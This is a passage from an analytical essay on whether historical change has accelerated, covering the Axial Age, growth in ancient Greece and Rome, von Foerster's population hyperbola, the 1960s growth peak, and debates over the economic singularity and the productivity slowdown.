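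He finds a further symmetry in energy. After the Big Bang, the rate of new phases was proportional to the square of the energy, and in human history the rate of milestones is proportional to its square root. But "energy" means the temperature of radiation in the first case and the world's yearly energy production in the second, so the matching formulas aren't evidence of a shared law.

There are several candidates for a common cause. Panov and colleagues emphasize that both arms build new structures by combining existing ones. This helps explain the order of events, since atoms had to come before cells, but not how long each step took. Chaisson's candidate is energy flow, which stars, animals and cities all need. A steady supply of energy made the acceleration possible but didn't set its pace, since the Sun has brightened by only about a third since life began, while the rate of milestones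 on the lists has risen many million-fold.

Information is a better candidate for the second arm. LePoire's *Exploring Time Patterns in Big History* distinguishes life, human evolution and civilization by how they process information, which is in DNA, brains and writing respectively. Each newer method lets useful changes spread faster, which could produce a real acceleration across all three. The early universe had no comparable process, because protons don't inherit improvements from earlier protons or pass them on.

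Cosmic and human events can sensibly share a timeline for teaching the history of the universe, but a trend in that timeline is a guide to the future only if whatever produced it is still operating. The cooling that produced the first atoms has no bearing on how soon the next invention will come. The Big Bang should therefore be left out, and so should the Milky Way. Omitting the Big Bang barely weakens the case for acceleration, since Panov's list begins with life and Korotayev's fit to Modis's list begins with the Milky Way.

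## Did change speed up in classical antiquity?

Historians can compare classical antiquity with the centuries before and after it, which nobody can do for the Big Bang. People who call it an acceleration usually make one of two claims. One is that philosophers and religious teachers from Greece to China changed how people thought about morality and power within a few centuries. The other is that population, cities and living standards grew faster. Either claim could be true without the other. The rate of change in the first is the number of societies that took up new beliefs and institutions per century, and in the second it is the percentage growth per year.

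### The Axial Age

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers made the claim about ideas famous in the late 1940s. He argued that Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets, Zoroaster and the Greek philosophers all lived between 800 and 200 BC, although China, India, Israel, Iran and Greece had little contact with one another. He called this period the Axial Age because he thought history turned on it. In his view, people began to question inherited myths, and religion became a matter of ethics. Later scholars added that rulers came to answer to a higher moral law. Panov's milestone list has an entry for the Axial Age, and Modis's entry for the Greeks includes the Buddha.

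Proposed dates for the Axial Age range from 1400 BC to AD 650, according to *A Systematic Assessment of “Axial Age” Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence* (Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues, 2018). Some scholars start the period early to include the pharaoh Akhenaten, and others end it late to include Muhammad. It is also unclear how new the period's ideas were. Many writers say that belief in a higher realm beyond the natural world first appeared in the Axial Age, but Abrutyn (2021), in *Reconceptualizing the Axial Age as the Re-emergence of Transcendence*, considers this an open question.

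To test the claim, Mullins and colleagues used Seshat, a database that records what historians and archaeologists know about past societies at 100-year intervals. They picked 12 traits that scholars associate with the Axial Age. Some are religious, such as all-knowing gods who punish wrongdoing, and others are political, such as rulers who are not gods, a formal legal code and ways to remove a bad ruler. They recorded which traits were present in ten regions over five thousand years. Five were Jaspers's regions, and the others were Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan. Earlier writers had mostly looked only at places where they already believed the change had happened.

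The traits were common in Jaspers's five regions by the late first millennium BC, as he would have expected. But many had appeared hundreds or thousands of years earlier. Egypt had several of them long before 800 BC, and by about 1500 BC the Hittites in Turkey may have had kings who were not considered gods. Of Jaspers's regions, only Greece lacked a fairly strong moral ideology before his period began. In Cambodia, something like an axial change came in the first millennium AD. The traits didn't always arrive together, and societies could lose them. When Italy became Christian, it gained a god who cared about morality, but its government became more autocratic.

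Mullins and colleagues accept that a yes-or-no record of 12 traits is a crude measure. It might miss a change in how strongly people held a belief. It also leaves out mathematics and natural philosophy, which are a large part of what people admire about the Greeks, and it can't directly measure whether people became more reflective. Others have looked for that change in ancient texts. One analysis found much more introspection in texts from the Axial Age onwards than in Bronze Age ones, while another found that introspection rose and fell with the culture.

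### A jump in each region, but at different dates

A later Seshat study, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), used a finer scale to measure the belief that supernatural forces punish or reward people for how they treat each other. A society scored 1 if it had all seven features of such a religion, and the score halved for each feature it lacked, to a minimum of about 0.008.

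Most societies scored either below 0.2 or above 0.8, so each region seems to have changed fairly quickly. But the regions changed at very different times. Egypt changed first, nearly 2,000 years before any other region in the sample. Mesopotamia and North India followed in the middle of the first millennium BC, within the period Jaspers identified, but most regions changed after AD 1. When quick local changes are this spread out, the total for all regions rises gradually.

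This is strong evidence against a single age in which most societies changed, but weaker evidence against a burst of invention. New ideas could have appeared close together in time and then spread slowly. A region that adopted Buddhism, Christianity or Islam after AD 1 counts as a late transition, even though the religion came from elsewhere and had roots in the Axial Age. Egypt is harder for Jaspers's supporters to explain, because it had a moralizing religion long before the Axial Age.

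The Seshat researchers have also tried to explain the timing. Whitehouse, François and colleagues suggest in *Was There Ever an Axial Age?* that societies needed more ethical government once they passed a certain size, because very large states ruled by force alone tended to collapse or be conquered. Different regions reached that size at different times, so axial changes happened repeatedly rather than in a single age. Turchin and colleagues found that moralizing religion appeared on average 300 years after a society became large and complex, typically with about 200,000 people. But size had no effect of its own once they allowed for military technology, cavalry and farm yields. Horse-riding nomads began using cavalry around 1000 BC, and it spread quickly across Eurasia. If warfare drove the rise of moralizing religion, we would expect some clustering in the following centuries even without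 a general speed-up in human thought.

### Did wealth produce the new religions?

If growing wealth caused the new religions, the claims about ideas and material growth would be connected. In *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015) compared eight of the most advanced regions of the ancient world. They measured affluence by energy capture, the energy each person obtains from food, fuel and other sources. Energy capture rose unusually far in the eastern Mediterranean, the Ganges valley and the river valleys of China just before new religions and philosophies appeared there, between about 500 and 300 BC. In their statistical model, affluence explained the timing, while population and political complexity did not. They suggested that people who feel secure care less about immediate gain and more about self-control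 and cooperation.

The study's result depends heavily on which religions it counts. Peter Turchin, a founder of Seshat, objected in a blog post that the study treated each region as either axial or not, and that it left out Egypt and Zoroastrianism. In *Does Affluence Lead to Asceticism?*, he also questioned the energy figures, which come from the historian Ian Morris, a co-author of the study, who describes them as very tentative. Turchin thought the figures gave the right overall trend since the Stone Age but were much less reliable in their details for the Iron Age, the period in question.

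Religion could also have caused affluence. In Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?*, the evolutionary biologist Bernard Crespi suggested that religion makes people cooperate more, which makes them richer. To test whether material security leads people to believe in moralizing gods, Purzycki, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions*, interviewed 592 people in eight societies, from hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to market towns in Brazil. People who didn't worry about having enough food were no more likely to believe in such gods. This is evidence against the proposed psychological mechanism, but people today mostly inherit their religion, so it isn't a direct test of how moralizing religions began.

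Turchin and colleagues found that higher farm yields were associated with more moralizing religion, most strongly at middling yields, but concluded that their results neither support nor reject the psychological theory. The link between wealth and religion is therefore plausible but unproven. It also isn't independent evidence that growth was fast in antiquity, because it relies on Morris's estimates of that growth.

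### How fast did Greece grow?

The best-studied case of ancient growth is Greece between about 800 and 300 BC. Ober (2022), in *Economic Development in Antiquity*, estimates that consumption per person roughly doubled in those 500 years, growing by about 0.15% a year. That is about twice the rate he gives for the Roman Empire at its height. The population of the Greek city-states grew at least tenfold, partly because Greeks founded new cities around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. By 300 BC, nearly a third of Greeks lived in towns of 5,000 or more people, a share that England reached only around 1800.

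Nobody recorded Greek output, so archaeologists rely on indirect measures. The table uses figures from Ober's summary for the Hoover Institution (2023). The growth rates are calculated from the multipliers.

| Measure | Period (centuries BC) | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 9th to 4th | 10–20 times | 0.5–0.6% |
| Floor area of houses | 9th to 4th | 3.5 times | 0.25% |
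| Household goods | 9th to 4th | 5–10 times | 0.3–0.5% |
| Consumption per person | 9th to 4th | 1.5–2 times | 0.08–0.14% |
| Recorded names in Attica, the region of Athens | 6th to 4th | 14 times | 1.3% |
| Number of coin hoards | 5th to 4th | 2 times | 0.7% |

These figures measure different things. More recorded names could mean that there were more people, or that people carved more inscriptions. The number of hoards depends partly on how often owners died or fled before they could dig them up. The economic historian who blogs as Pseudoerasmus points out in *Economic Growth in Ancient Greece* (2015) that only house size and consumption bear directly on living standards.

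Wages are a better measure of how well off people were. According to Ober, a labourer in Athens in the late fourth century BC could buy 13 to 16 litres of wheat with a day's pay, about four times bare subsistence. A review in The American Conservative compares this with 10 to 17 litres in Holland between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and about 3.5 litres for most people in the early Roman Empire. But Athens was the richest of the large Greek cities, so it may not be typical.

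Growth of 0.15% a year was impressive for its time, but it was no faster than in other successful economies before the industrial revolution. Pseudoerasmus (2015), in *Ian Morris’s calculations about the ancient Greek economy*, quotes estimates that British output per person grew by 0.18% a year between 1270 and 1700.

### Growth or recovery?

Greek growth also looks faster when it is measured from a low point, because it then includes the recovery. The palace societies of Bronze Age Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, and population and consumption fell sharply. Tom Barson, a reader of Pseudoerasmus's blog, used population densities and areas from Morris's work to calculate that Greece had about 1 million people in 1200 BC, 300,000 in 730 BC and 2.25 million in 500 BC. On those figures, the population grew by about 0.9% a year from 730 to 500 BC, but by only 0.12% a year over the whole period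 from 1200 BC. Ober thinks that Greece had already recovered by 800 BC, in which case nearly all the later growth was new. These accounts conflict, and how exceptional Greece was depends largely on which is right.

Pseudoerasmus thinks most of the growth came from recovery and new land in the colonies, and argues that Morris's figures are impossible. He calculates that if population density rose three- to fivefold and living standards rose by 50–100%, output per person must have grown by 0.3–0.46% a year, about as fast as in Britain during the early industrial revolution.

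This calculation confuses output per person with output per hectare. Suppose 1,000 people each produce $1,000 of goods, and later 5,000 people on the same land each produce $2,000. Total output and output per hectare have both grown tenfold, but output per person has only doubled. The ancient historian Sean Manning made essentially this point in the comments. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because the land would have had to support several times as much production without much new technology. But Greeks could have farmed empty land, worked their fields harder, or made goods to trade for foreign grain. Morris may also have overestimated population growth.

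Morris, in *Economic Growth and State Capacity in the Ancient World*, reports growth similar to Greece's in the Ganges and Yellow River valleys during the first millennium BC. This makes a real speed-up across Eurasia more believable. It also weakens Ober's explanation, which attributes Greek growth mostly to the rules and competition of independent city-states, because India and China grew under quite different governments.

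### Rome: an index, lead and shipwrecks

The ancient Mediterranean economy was biggest under Rome, after the Greek peak. In his 2013 book *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris scores societies over thousands of years on a social development index. The index combines energy capture per person, the size of the largest city, military power and information technology. Each measure is worth up to 250 points, the leading society's score on that measure in AD 2000. The leading societies of western Eurasia roughly doubled their total score during the first millennium BC and reached about 43 points under Rome in the first century AD. The score then fell by about a third, and the West didn't return to the Roman level until around 1700. Song China reached nearly the same level around 1100.

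Rome's score depends mostly on energy capture, the part that Turchin considers shaky for this period. Nearly all the rest comes from the size of the city of Rome, which had about a million inhabitants. A city that large may reflect its rulers' power more than the economy's productivity. In *The growth of Greek cities in the first millennium BC*, Morris (2005) shows how the largest Greek cities grew from 1,000–2,000 people to 400,000–500,000 over a thousand years, and argues that political power was always the main cause. Rulers could feed a huge capital by taxing a large territory, even if farmers there produced no more than before.

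Physical traces depend less on a historian's judgement. Smelting silver ore releases lead into the air, and some of it settled on Greenland, where yearly snowfall buried it in layers. In 2018 Joseph McConnell and colleagues used precisely dated ice to estimate European lead emissions between 1100 BC and AD 800. Emissions rose as the Phoenicians expanded, rose faster under Carthage and Rome, and peaked in the first two centuries of the Roman Empire. They fell steeply during the Antonine plague, which began in AD 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years.

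Lead in the ice clearly shows that mining boomed and then collapsed. But mining was a small part of an economy in which most people farmed, so lead emissions could double without people eating any better. Much of the lead came from silver mines in Spain, and the amount depended on which mines were open and how many coins the state needed.

Shipwrecks are a rough guide to sea trade. In 1992 the archaeologist A. J. Parker catalogued more than a thousand ancient and medieval wrecks in the Mediterranean, and their number peaks around the first centuries BC and AD. But divers find wrecks mainly by their amphorae, the clay jars in which merchants shipped wine and oil. When merchants switched to wooden barrels, which rot, their wrecks became much harder to find, so the later fall in the number of wrecks exaggerates the fall in trade. Divers have also searched some coasts far more thoroughly than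 others, and many wrecks can be dated only to within a century or two. Still, the wreck and lead records agree on the general timing, even though they have quite different weaknesses.

### Did antiquity run ahead of the population curve?

Greek and Roman growth might have been too local to affect the world as a whole. World population allows a rough check, using a rounded version of the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted:

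population in millions = 215,000/(2027 − t)

This gives 215,000/2,026, or about 106 million people, for AD 1 and 215,000/1,027, or about 209 million, for AD 1000. The table compares these figures with the estimates in McEvedy and Jones's atlas and those by the economist Angus Maddison, the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben and the United Nations.

| Estimate | AD 1 (millions) | Compared with curve | AD 1000 (millions) | Compared with curve |
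|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 1.6 times | 265 | 1.3 times |
| Maddison | 231 | 2.2 times | 268 | 1.3 times |
| Biraben | 255 | 2.4 times | 254 | 1.2 times |
| United Nations | 300 | 2.8 times | 310 | 1.5 times |

All four put the world well ahead of the curve in AD 1 and much less far ahead in 1000. Even on the lowest estimate, the curve doesn't reach the population of AD 1 until about 762. This lead of about 760 years had shrunk to about 215 by 1000 and to about 20 by 1500, when McEvedy and Jones put the population at 425 million.

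McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world had 14 million people in 3000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC. The curve gives 71 million for 1000 BC, so world population was below the curve before antiquity and rose above it during the first millennium BC.

| Period | Growth per year, McEvedy and Jones | Growth per year, curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 0.04% |
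| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.07% |

On these figures, the growth rate doubled and then fell to about a third of its peak, while the hyperbola predicts a slow, steady rise. But the early numbers are poor, and the uncertainty for AD 1 is 75%, so a lead of 60% could be an error. The lead is larger in the other three estimates, but the four are not independent.

The lost lead is also a problem for Kremer's simple model, in which a population ahead of the curve should pull further ahead. Starting from 170 million people in AD 1, the same equation gives about 800 million by 1000 and an infinite number in 1266. Growth after AD 1 was about half as fast as the equation predicts. Plagues and the collapse of empires could explain the difference, and Roodman's model allows for such shocks, but a shock lasting most of a thousand years is too large to treat as a small correction to a smooth curve.

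### Efflorescences

The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls growth of this kind an efflorescence, which the Hoover Institution quotes him as defining as "a relatively sharp, often unexpected upturn in significant demographic and economic indices". New institutions and cultural achievements usually come with it. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, Goldstone (2002) rejects the usual view that economies barely grew before the industrial revolution except when recovering from crises. He points to bursts of rising population, living standards, urbanization and technology in medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China, among others. In Goldstone's view, none of these societies kept income per person rising sharply for more than two or three generations of population growth.

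Greece fits the description well, except that its growth lasted much longer. Ober considers it an efflorescence of about 500 years. Consumption per person in core Greece peaked between 400 and 300 BC and, according to The American Conservative, returned to ordinary pre-modern levels after a century of Roman rule. Core Greece didn't regain its classical population or level of urbanization until the early twentieth century.

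Antiquity looks more like several overlapping bursts of growth than one. Greek consumption peaked about 400 years before the lead emissions and Morris's index did, and most Romans were poorer than the Athenians had been. Combining the best figures from each place can make growth look longer and steadier than it was in any one of them.

The sources of growth help explain why it ended. Ober notes that technology played a fairly small part in Greece. Settling new land, joining separate markets and letting people specialize can all raise output for a long time, but once the good land is taken and the markets are connected, growth slows unless something else replaces them. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, defines modern growth as a sustained acceleration of income per person through innovation in energy, materials, transport and industry all at once, which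 antiquity lacked.

Antiquity was therefore an acceleration in the sense that growth rates rose, probably for several centuries and in several parts of Eurasia. It wasn't a break, because the higher rates didn't last. Some of the gains did last, since the world had more people in AD 1000 than in 1000 BC and scholars still had Euclid's proofs, but these were higher levels rather than a higher rate of growth. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, population growth between 1000 BC and AD 1 was double the 0.06% a year of the previous two thousand years, but with the slump that followed, the average from 1000 BC to AD 1000 was only about 0.08%.

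## Did the 1960s speed change up or stop it from speeding up?

Some writers see the 1960s as part of a great speed-up in technology, culture and human pressure on the planet, while others think that thousands of years of acceleration ended then. They disagree even though the decade is documented by censuses, national accounts and weekly music charts. Historians of antiquity have to infer growth from the floors of houses and the lead in Greenland's ice. Growth rates in this section are percentages per year.

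### The Great Acceleration

Environmental scientists use the term "Great Acceleration" for the steep rise in human activity and environmental damage since about 1950. In 2015 the climate scientist Will Steffen and colleagues illustrated it with 24 graphs of quantities such as energy use, fertilizer, large dams and lost tropical forest, and nearly all of them climb steeply after 1950. The graphs have linear axes, which can make even steady exponential growth seem to speed up suddenly, so the growth rates are worth checking.

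Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 2 billion tonnes in 1900, 6 billion in 1950, 15 billion in 1970 and 38 billion in 2023. They grew by about 2.2% a year from 1900 to 1950, 4.7% from 1950 to 1970, and 1.8% since then. Emissions growth did speed up after 1950, but the faster percentage growth lasted only a couple of decades.

The effects of those emissions have kept accelerating, because carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The concentration measured at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii rose by less than 1 part per million a year in the 1960s and by about 2.4 in the 2010s.

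The ecological footprint is the number of Earths needed to renew what people use. It passed one in 1970 and is now about 1.7, according to *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that global temperature has tracked population much more closely since 1962 than it did before 1950, and that population predicts temperature, footprint and emissions better than energy use per person does. These correlations are weak evidence that population is the main cause, since any two quantities that rise steadily for sixty years will correlate strongly. Population Matters, a charity that campaigns for a smaller population, supported part of the work.

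Moore's law also dates from the 1960s. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he forecast that this would continue. Ten years later he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which lowers the annual growth rate from 100% to about 41%. That growth is still very fast, but it is steady and slower than before. The economist William Nordhaus found that computing had also sped up earlier. The cost of a calculation began to fall much faster around 1945, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones.

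### A revolution in pop music?

It is harder to say whether culture changed faster, because culture has no obvious unit. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues tried to measure it in songs in *The evolution of popular music* (2015). They took 30-second clips of 17,094 songs that reached the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1960 and 2010. They used software to describe each clip by its chord changes and its timbre, such as loud guitars or mellow voices. They then divided the fifty years into three-month periods and calculated how much each period's music differed from that of every other.

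A stylistic revolution should show up as a date when the music of the few years after it differs sharply from that of the few years before, with each period fairly uniform. Mauch and colleagues found three such dates, around 1964, 1983 and 1991. In 1964 soul and rock expanded while doo-wop declined. The main trends had begun before the Beatles released "I Want to Hold Your Hand" in the United States on 26 December 1963, although the change is usually attributed to the arrival of British bands. The Beatles and the Rolling Stones were ahead of some of these trends and probably strengthened them.

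This supports the idea that American pop changed unusually fast in the mid-1960s. It doesn't show that culture permanently sped up, because the rate of change fell to between a quarter and a sixth of its peak after each revolution. The largest of the three revolutions was in 1991, when rap spread through the charts. The data begin in 1960, so they can't show whether pop changed faster in 1964 than during the rise of rock and roll around 1955. Mauch and colleagues wanted to extend the series back to the 1940s for this reason.

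The statistics also have a problem. To decide which peaks were significant, the researchers compared them with a version of the data in which the distances were shuffled at random. Shuffling removes the ordinary similarity between one year's music and the next, so music that drifted at a constant speed, without any revolutions, could still pass the test. Underwood, Long and colleagues reanalysed the data in *You say you found a revolution* (2016). According to *historical direction and popular music* (2016), they considered the original claim overstated and reached more modest conclusions.

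Other musical measures give different dates. In *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, Hamilton and Pearce (2024) transcribed the melodies of the top five American songs of each year from 1950 onwards. They found large changes in 1975 and 2000, both towards simpler melodies, and a smaller one in 1996, but none in the 1960s. Their sample has only 366 songs, and a new style may take years to climb from lower in the chart into the top five. *A computational study on outliers in world music* cites an analysis of almost 25,000 recordings from 1922 to 2010, in which the most influential songs were more innovative in the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. The musical evidence for faster change in the 1960s is therefore only one of three bursts in one kind of data.

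### When population left the hyperbola

The evidence that acceleration ended is strongest for world population. The table compares von Foerster's formula, which gives an infinite population on 13 November 2026, with UN estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth rate | Formula's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.49 | 2.45 | 1.74% | 1.3% |
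| 1963 | 3.19 | 2.94 | 2.28% | 1.6% |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 1.76% | 2.7% |
| 2025 | 8.23 | 131 | 0.84% | 72% |

In the 1960s population grew faster than the formula predicted. The growth rate peaked in 1963 and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s, but by then the population was so far ahead that the formula's figure didn't catch up until around 1993. Anyone who looked only at the number of people would therefore have noticed the change thirty years late. The delay also explains why the historian Alan MacEachern could tell Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula was fairly accurate until about 1993.

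After that the formula failed quickly. It gives 11.2 billion people for 2010, when there were 7.0 billion. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Even if the singularity came 5.5 years later, which is the stated margin of error, the formula would still give about 33 billion people for November 2026.

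Von Foerster didn't expect his prediction to come true. The date, 13 November, was his birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that can regulate themselves. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families.

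The world birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis indicating that humanity as a whole is probably below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. In most countries the birth rate fell because people wanted fewer children, though a few governments forced the change, most notably China's with its one-child policy.

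### The demographic transition

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. In a poor farming society, both birth and death rates are high, so the population grows slowly. Better food, sanitation and medicine then lower the death rate. The birth rate stays high for a while, so the population grows fast. Later the birth rate falls too, and growth slows again. The transition was beginning in Britain while Malthus was writing, according to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), so he described the old pattern just as it was starting to break down.

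Population grew fast in the 1950s and 1960s because much of the world was in the middle stage of the demographic transition at the same time. The exact peak is also partly due to China, where births recovered strongly after the famine of 1959–61. Growth then slowed because of fewer births, not more deaths, since life expectancy kept rising.

Bradshaw and colleagues compared the population's growth rate with its size in each year since 1800. Until 1949, each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.33 to 0.46 percentage points higher. Von Foerster's formula implies about 0.55 points, so the population was roughly following a hyperbola like his, but a somewhat gentler one. Since 1962, each extra billion has been associated with a growth rate about 0.24 points lower. The population therefore changed from roughly hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with population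 size, to logistic growth, in which it falls in a straight line as the population rises.

Growth rates began to fall around 1960 in Europe, North America, Latin America and eastern Asia, after 1975 in the other regions, and only around 2010 in sub-Saharan Africa. The world peak in the 1960s therefore combines regional peaks spread over half a century.

The logistic line fits the years since 1962 closely, with an R² of 0.95. Bradshaw and colleagues extend it to a maximum population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion and suggest that environmental limits may partly explain the slowdown. But population has risen every year since 1962, so anything that gradually lowered birth rates would produce the same line. Growth also slowed first in the richer regions, which is hard to explain by a shortage of resources. If world fertility is already below replacement, the maximum will probably be lower than they estimate.

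Population would soon have stopped following the hyperbola even if parents had kept having large families. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a theoretical maximum for human population growth of about 3% a year, and von Foerster's formula passes that rate at the end of 1993. A few countries have briefly grown by nearly 4% a year, which the formula reaches in 2002. The demographic transition therefore ended hyperbolic growth at most a few decades early.

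### Did economic acceleration end with it?

In a 2019 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the end of hyperbolic population growth had also "cancelled" the economic singularity. He credited most of the essay's good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano. The essay centred on a graph of how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The doubling times fell for thousands of years along a nearly straight line that pointed to the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 they stopped falling, and the economy has since grown at a roughly steady rate.

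Alexander's explanation relies on the feedback loop between people and ideas. In the twentieth century, parents stopped turning extra income into extra children, so wealth no longer produced more researchers. Machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing workers, but they couldn't invent better machines. Alexander thought AI might one day restore the link between wealth and research.

One reader objected to how Alexander had drawn the graph, which has logarithmic scales on both axes and counts years before 2020 on the horizontal one. Alexander said he chose 2020 arbitrarily, to avoid negative numbers, but the choice greatly affects where recent points fall. On a simple hyperbola, the doubling time is half the time left until the singularity. With a reference date of 2020, the economy should have been doubling every 5 years in 2010. With a reference date of 2100, it should have been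 doubling every 45 years. The actual doubling time was about 19 years, much longer than the first date implies and much shorter than the second implies. When the reader redrew the graph with 2050 or 2100, the recent points moved closer together and a straight line could pass near them.

Alexander replied with a version by Christiano that plots growth against the size of the economy instead of the date, so it needs no reference year. He said it showed the same pattern. This is the right kind of test, and Angus Maddison's estimates of world output allow a simple version of it. Roodman's model implies that the growth rate rises by about 46% each time the economy doubles. The last column applies this rule to the size of the economy at the start of each period, with 1870–1913 as the baseline.

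| Period | Output at start (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Actual growth rate | Doubling time | Predicted growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.1 | 2.1% | 33 years | – |
| 1913–1950 | 2.7 | 1.8% | 38 years | 3.5% |
| 1950–1973 | 5.3 | 4.9% | 14 years | 5.0% |
| 1973–2001 | 16.0 | 3.1% | 23 years | 9.2% |

Growth was well below the rule's prediction during the two world wars and the Depression, and almost exactly matched it from 1950 to 1973. After 1973 it was a third of the prediction. World output therefore did stop accelerating, and this finding is not an artifact of counting back from 2020.

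The date when acceleration ended is less certain. On these figures, the economy was still growing at its fastest in the 1960s and began to slow around 1973. Part of the fast growth after 1950 came from Europe and Japan rebuilding and adopting methods that American firms already used. World output grew by an average of 3.0% a year from 1913 to 1973, almost the same as in the following three decades. Someone who treats the wars and the boom as one long disturbance could say that acceleration ended as early as the First World War.

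The reader also pointed out that Alexander had left out many available estimates. The graph omits everything before 10,000 BC, points near AD 1 and in the 1100s and 1200s, and all the periods when output shrank. A shrinking economy has no doubling time, so those periods can't appear on this kind of graph. The omissions make the long acceleration look much smoother than it was, and plotting against output doesn't restore the missing points. They hardly affect the flattening after 1960, because the modern figures are much better.

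Alexander therefore goes much too far in claiming that an ancient Egyptian or a Roman could have used the line to predict a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Even von Foerster's group allowed that a prediction by Charlemagne could have been off by up to 300 years.

### Fewer children or harder ideas?

A shortage of births in the 1960s can't have slowed invention in the 1970s, because a child born in 1963 would not have started a research career until the late 1980s. Slower population growth can reduce total output directly, because it adds fewer workers and consumers, but this effect was small. Growth in world output fell by about 1.8 percentage points between 1950–73 and 1973–2001. Slower population growth accounts for about 0.3 points of that fall, and slower growth in output per person for the other 1.5.

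The theory also makes the wrong prediction about productivity. In Kremer's simple model, technology improves in proportion to the number of people, whatever the population's growth rate. There are about 2.6 times as many people now as in 1963, so technology should be improving about 2.6 times as fast. The end of hyperbolic population growth can explain why technological progress didn't accelerate towards infinity, but not why it slowed down.

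American productivity growth slowed after 1970. The economist Robert Gordon estimated how much the United States could produce from the same labour and capital. This amount rose by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only 0.6% a year between 1970 and 1994. Growth recovered to 1.0% in the following decade, when firms adopted computers and the Internet, then fell to 0.4% between 2004 and 2014.

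Gordon's explanation is that a few great inventions, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, transformed daily life once and could not do so again. A city can replace its horses with cars only once. Computers changed offices and entertainment but had less effect on food, housing and transport. His explanation fits the long American boom and the short revival after 1994, but it is hard to test because nobody can predict how much growth an invention will still produce.

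Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose figures Roodman used, argue more generally that ideas have become harder to find. Their best example is Moore's law. Chip makers kept the number of transistors doubling for decades, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Alexander accepted that this was part of the explanation. He also noted that a growing share of people had gone into research, which for a time made up for slower population growth.

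Other economists blame the oil crisis of 1973, when the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The timing fits well, but oil became cheap again in 1986 and American productivity growth didn't recover until the mid-1990s. The end of post-war catching up explains much of the slowdown in Europe and Japan, but not in the United States, which had no richer country to copy. Some of the recent slowdown may come from free digital services that aren't counted in output figures, but that can't explain the slowdown of the 1970s, because those services didn't exist yet.

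The most convincing explanation for the slowdown seems to be that new ideas became harder to find and catch-up growth ended. Both affect output per person, where most of the slowdown occurred. The fall in births probably matters more for the future, because research cannot rely for much longer on a growing population to supply more researchers.

### The fastest decade and the end of acceleration

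Whether change is still speeding up depends on the quantity and on whether one counts percentages or amounts.

| Quantity | Percentage growth rate | Amount added each year |
|---|---|---|
| World population | peaked in 1963 | peaked in 1990 |
| World output | peaked between 1950 and 1973 | higher now than in the 1960s |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | peaked between 1950 and 1970 | about the same since 1950, on average |
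| Carbon dioxide in the air | higher now than in the 1960s | higher now than in the 1960s |
| Components on a chip | lower since the 1970s | far higher now than in the 1960s |

The two readings of the 1960s are compatible because a growth rate stops rising when it reaches its peak. Population, output and emissions grew by a larger percentage than in any earlier period of similar length, so people who remember the decade as a time of exceptionally fast change are right about those three measures. The long rise in the growth rates of population and output also ended at about the same time, as Alexander says.

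The population trend did break in the 1960s, but downwards. Growth ran above von Foerster's curve for about a quarter of a century and has been below it for about fifty years.

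## How long does it take to recognise a change of trend?

The world population growth rate peaked in 1963, but someone who only compared the population with von Foerster's formula would have noticed nothing until about 1993. Delays like this are common because nobody can tell at first whether a change will last. The delay depends mostly on how big the change is and how much the series varies from year to year. This section gives growth rates in percent per year, except for AI systems, whose progress researchers measure in index points per year or in doubling times.

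### Testing for a break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a known date. The test fits a single line to the whole series, then separate lines to the years before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is more than chance would produce.

Suppose growth averages 2.0% for 20 years and 3.6% for the next 20. The lines are flat here, because each is just an average growth rate. Let S₁ be the sum of the squared errors around the overall average of 2.8%, S₂ the sum around the two separate averages, and n the number of years:

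F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂/(n − 2))

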